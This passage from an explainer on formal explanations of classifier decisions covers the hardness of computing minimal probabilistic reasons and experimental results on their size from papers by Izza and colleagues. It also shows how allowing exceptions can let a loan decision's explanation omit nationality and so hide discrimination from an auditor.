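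Kozachinskiy's proof creates this gap by giving a decision tree a second way to answer yes. He starts with a tree for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some features as true can make a yes very likely. He then adds a much larger number of new features and lets the tree also answer yes if all of them are true. In the instance, every feature is true. If fixing some of the original features makes a yes very likely in the original tree, a small reason exists. Otherwise, a reason has to fix nearly all the new features, since each one left free halves the chance that they are all true.

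*Unifying Formal Explanations* finds that the problem gets easier if we average over decisions. Pick an applicant at random, then pick another who matches her on a chosen set of features. How likely are they to get the same decision? If they match only on savings, the probability is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{8}.$$

If they also match on employment, it rises to 3/4, because two employed applicants agree half the time and two unemployed applicants always agree. For our applicant, adding employment to savings lowers the probability of approval, but it makes decisions more predictable on average. The paper proves that adding a feature never lowers this average. The deletion procedure therefore finds a minimal set in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also does so for any model that runs in polynomial time, including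 neural networks, if we draw inputs from a dataset.

However, such a set describes the classifier's decisions in general and doesn't explain why our applicant got her loan. For a single decision by a neural network or tree ensemble, finding a minimal probabilistic reason remains NP-hard even when we draw inputs from a dataset. The task is easy with the same dataset when $d = 1$, so the difficulty comes from allowing exceptions.

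### How much shorter they are

Izza and colleagues suggest settling for locally minimal sets, which they can compute in polynomial time for decision trees and several other classifiers. Locally minimal sets that are not truly minimal seem to be rare. In experiments with decision trees, 99.8% of the computed sets were truly minimal.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, a later paper by Izza and colleagues, extends the approach to random forests and neural networks. They start from an exact minimal reason and try to remove more features, estimating the probability after each removal. For random forests, they estimate it by sampling. About 4,600 random inputs are enough to estimate the probability to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. With $d = 0.95$, the reasons they obtained had these average sizes.

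| Dataset | Features | Exact reason | Probabilistic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| German credit | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Adult (income) | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 11 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Parity | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Across all 17 datasets, the average falls from 8.4 features to 4.0. The parity data are an exception. Parity depends on whether the number of true features is odd or even, so freeing even one relevant feature reduces the probability to 1/2. As a result, almost no features can be removed when a forest has learned parity.

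Izza and colleagues tested neural networks with binary weights that tell two handwritten digits apart, and required probabilistic reasons to hold with 99% probability. Exact reasons averaged 19 to 30 pixels, depending on the digits, and probabilistic ones averaged 9 to 13. Finding an exact reason took about half a second, but finding a probabilistic one took nearly two and a half minutes on average because the solver had to estimate counts. Eleven of 100 attempts timed out for the network that distinguished 0 from 8.

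These are large reductions, and a person can take in three features far more easily than twelve. However, the 95% is a share of all possible inputs, so it is a poor guide to real cases. For the lender, {V} gives approval with probability 3/4 if all applicants are equally likely. Suppose instead that 90% of applicants with high savings have jobs, and that 30% of those with jobs have high salaries. The lender then approves only 27% + 10% = 37% of applicants with high savings. Probabilistic reasons computed over all possible inputs are still open to the objection about impossible inputs, since they count those inputs too. A realistic distribution would avoid this, but someone has to estimate one, and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* leaves the search for efficient methods with correlated features to future work.

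Allowing exceptions can also hide the feature that matters most to an auditor. Suppose the lender's form asks for nationality, with 50 possible answers, and the lender rejects everyone from one particular country. Our applicant comes from another country. Every exact reason for her approval includes her nationality, because changing it to the rejected country would change the decision. But if all the answers are equally likely, {E,S} gives approval with probability 98%. With $d = 0.95$, her minimal probabilistic reason can therefore be {E,S}, which omits nationality and so doesn't reveal the discrimination.
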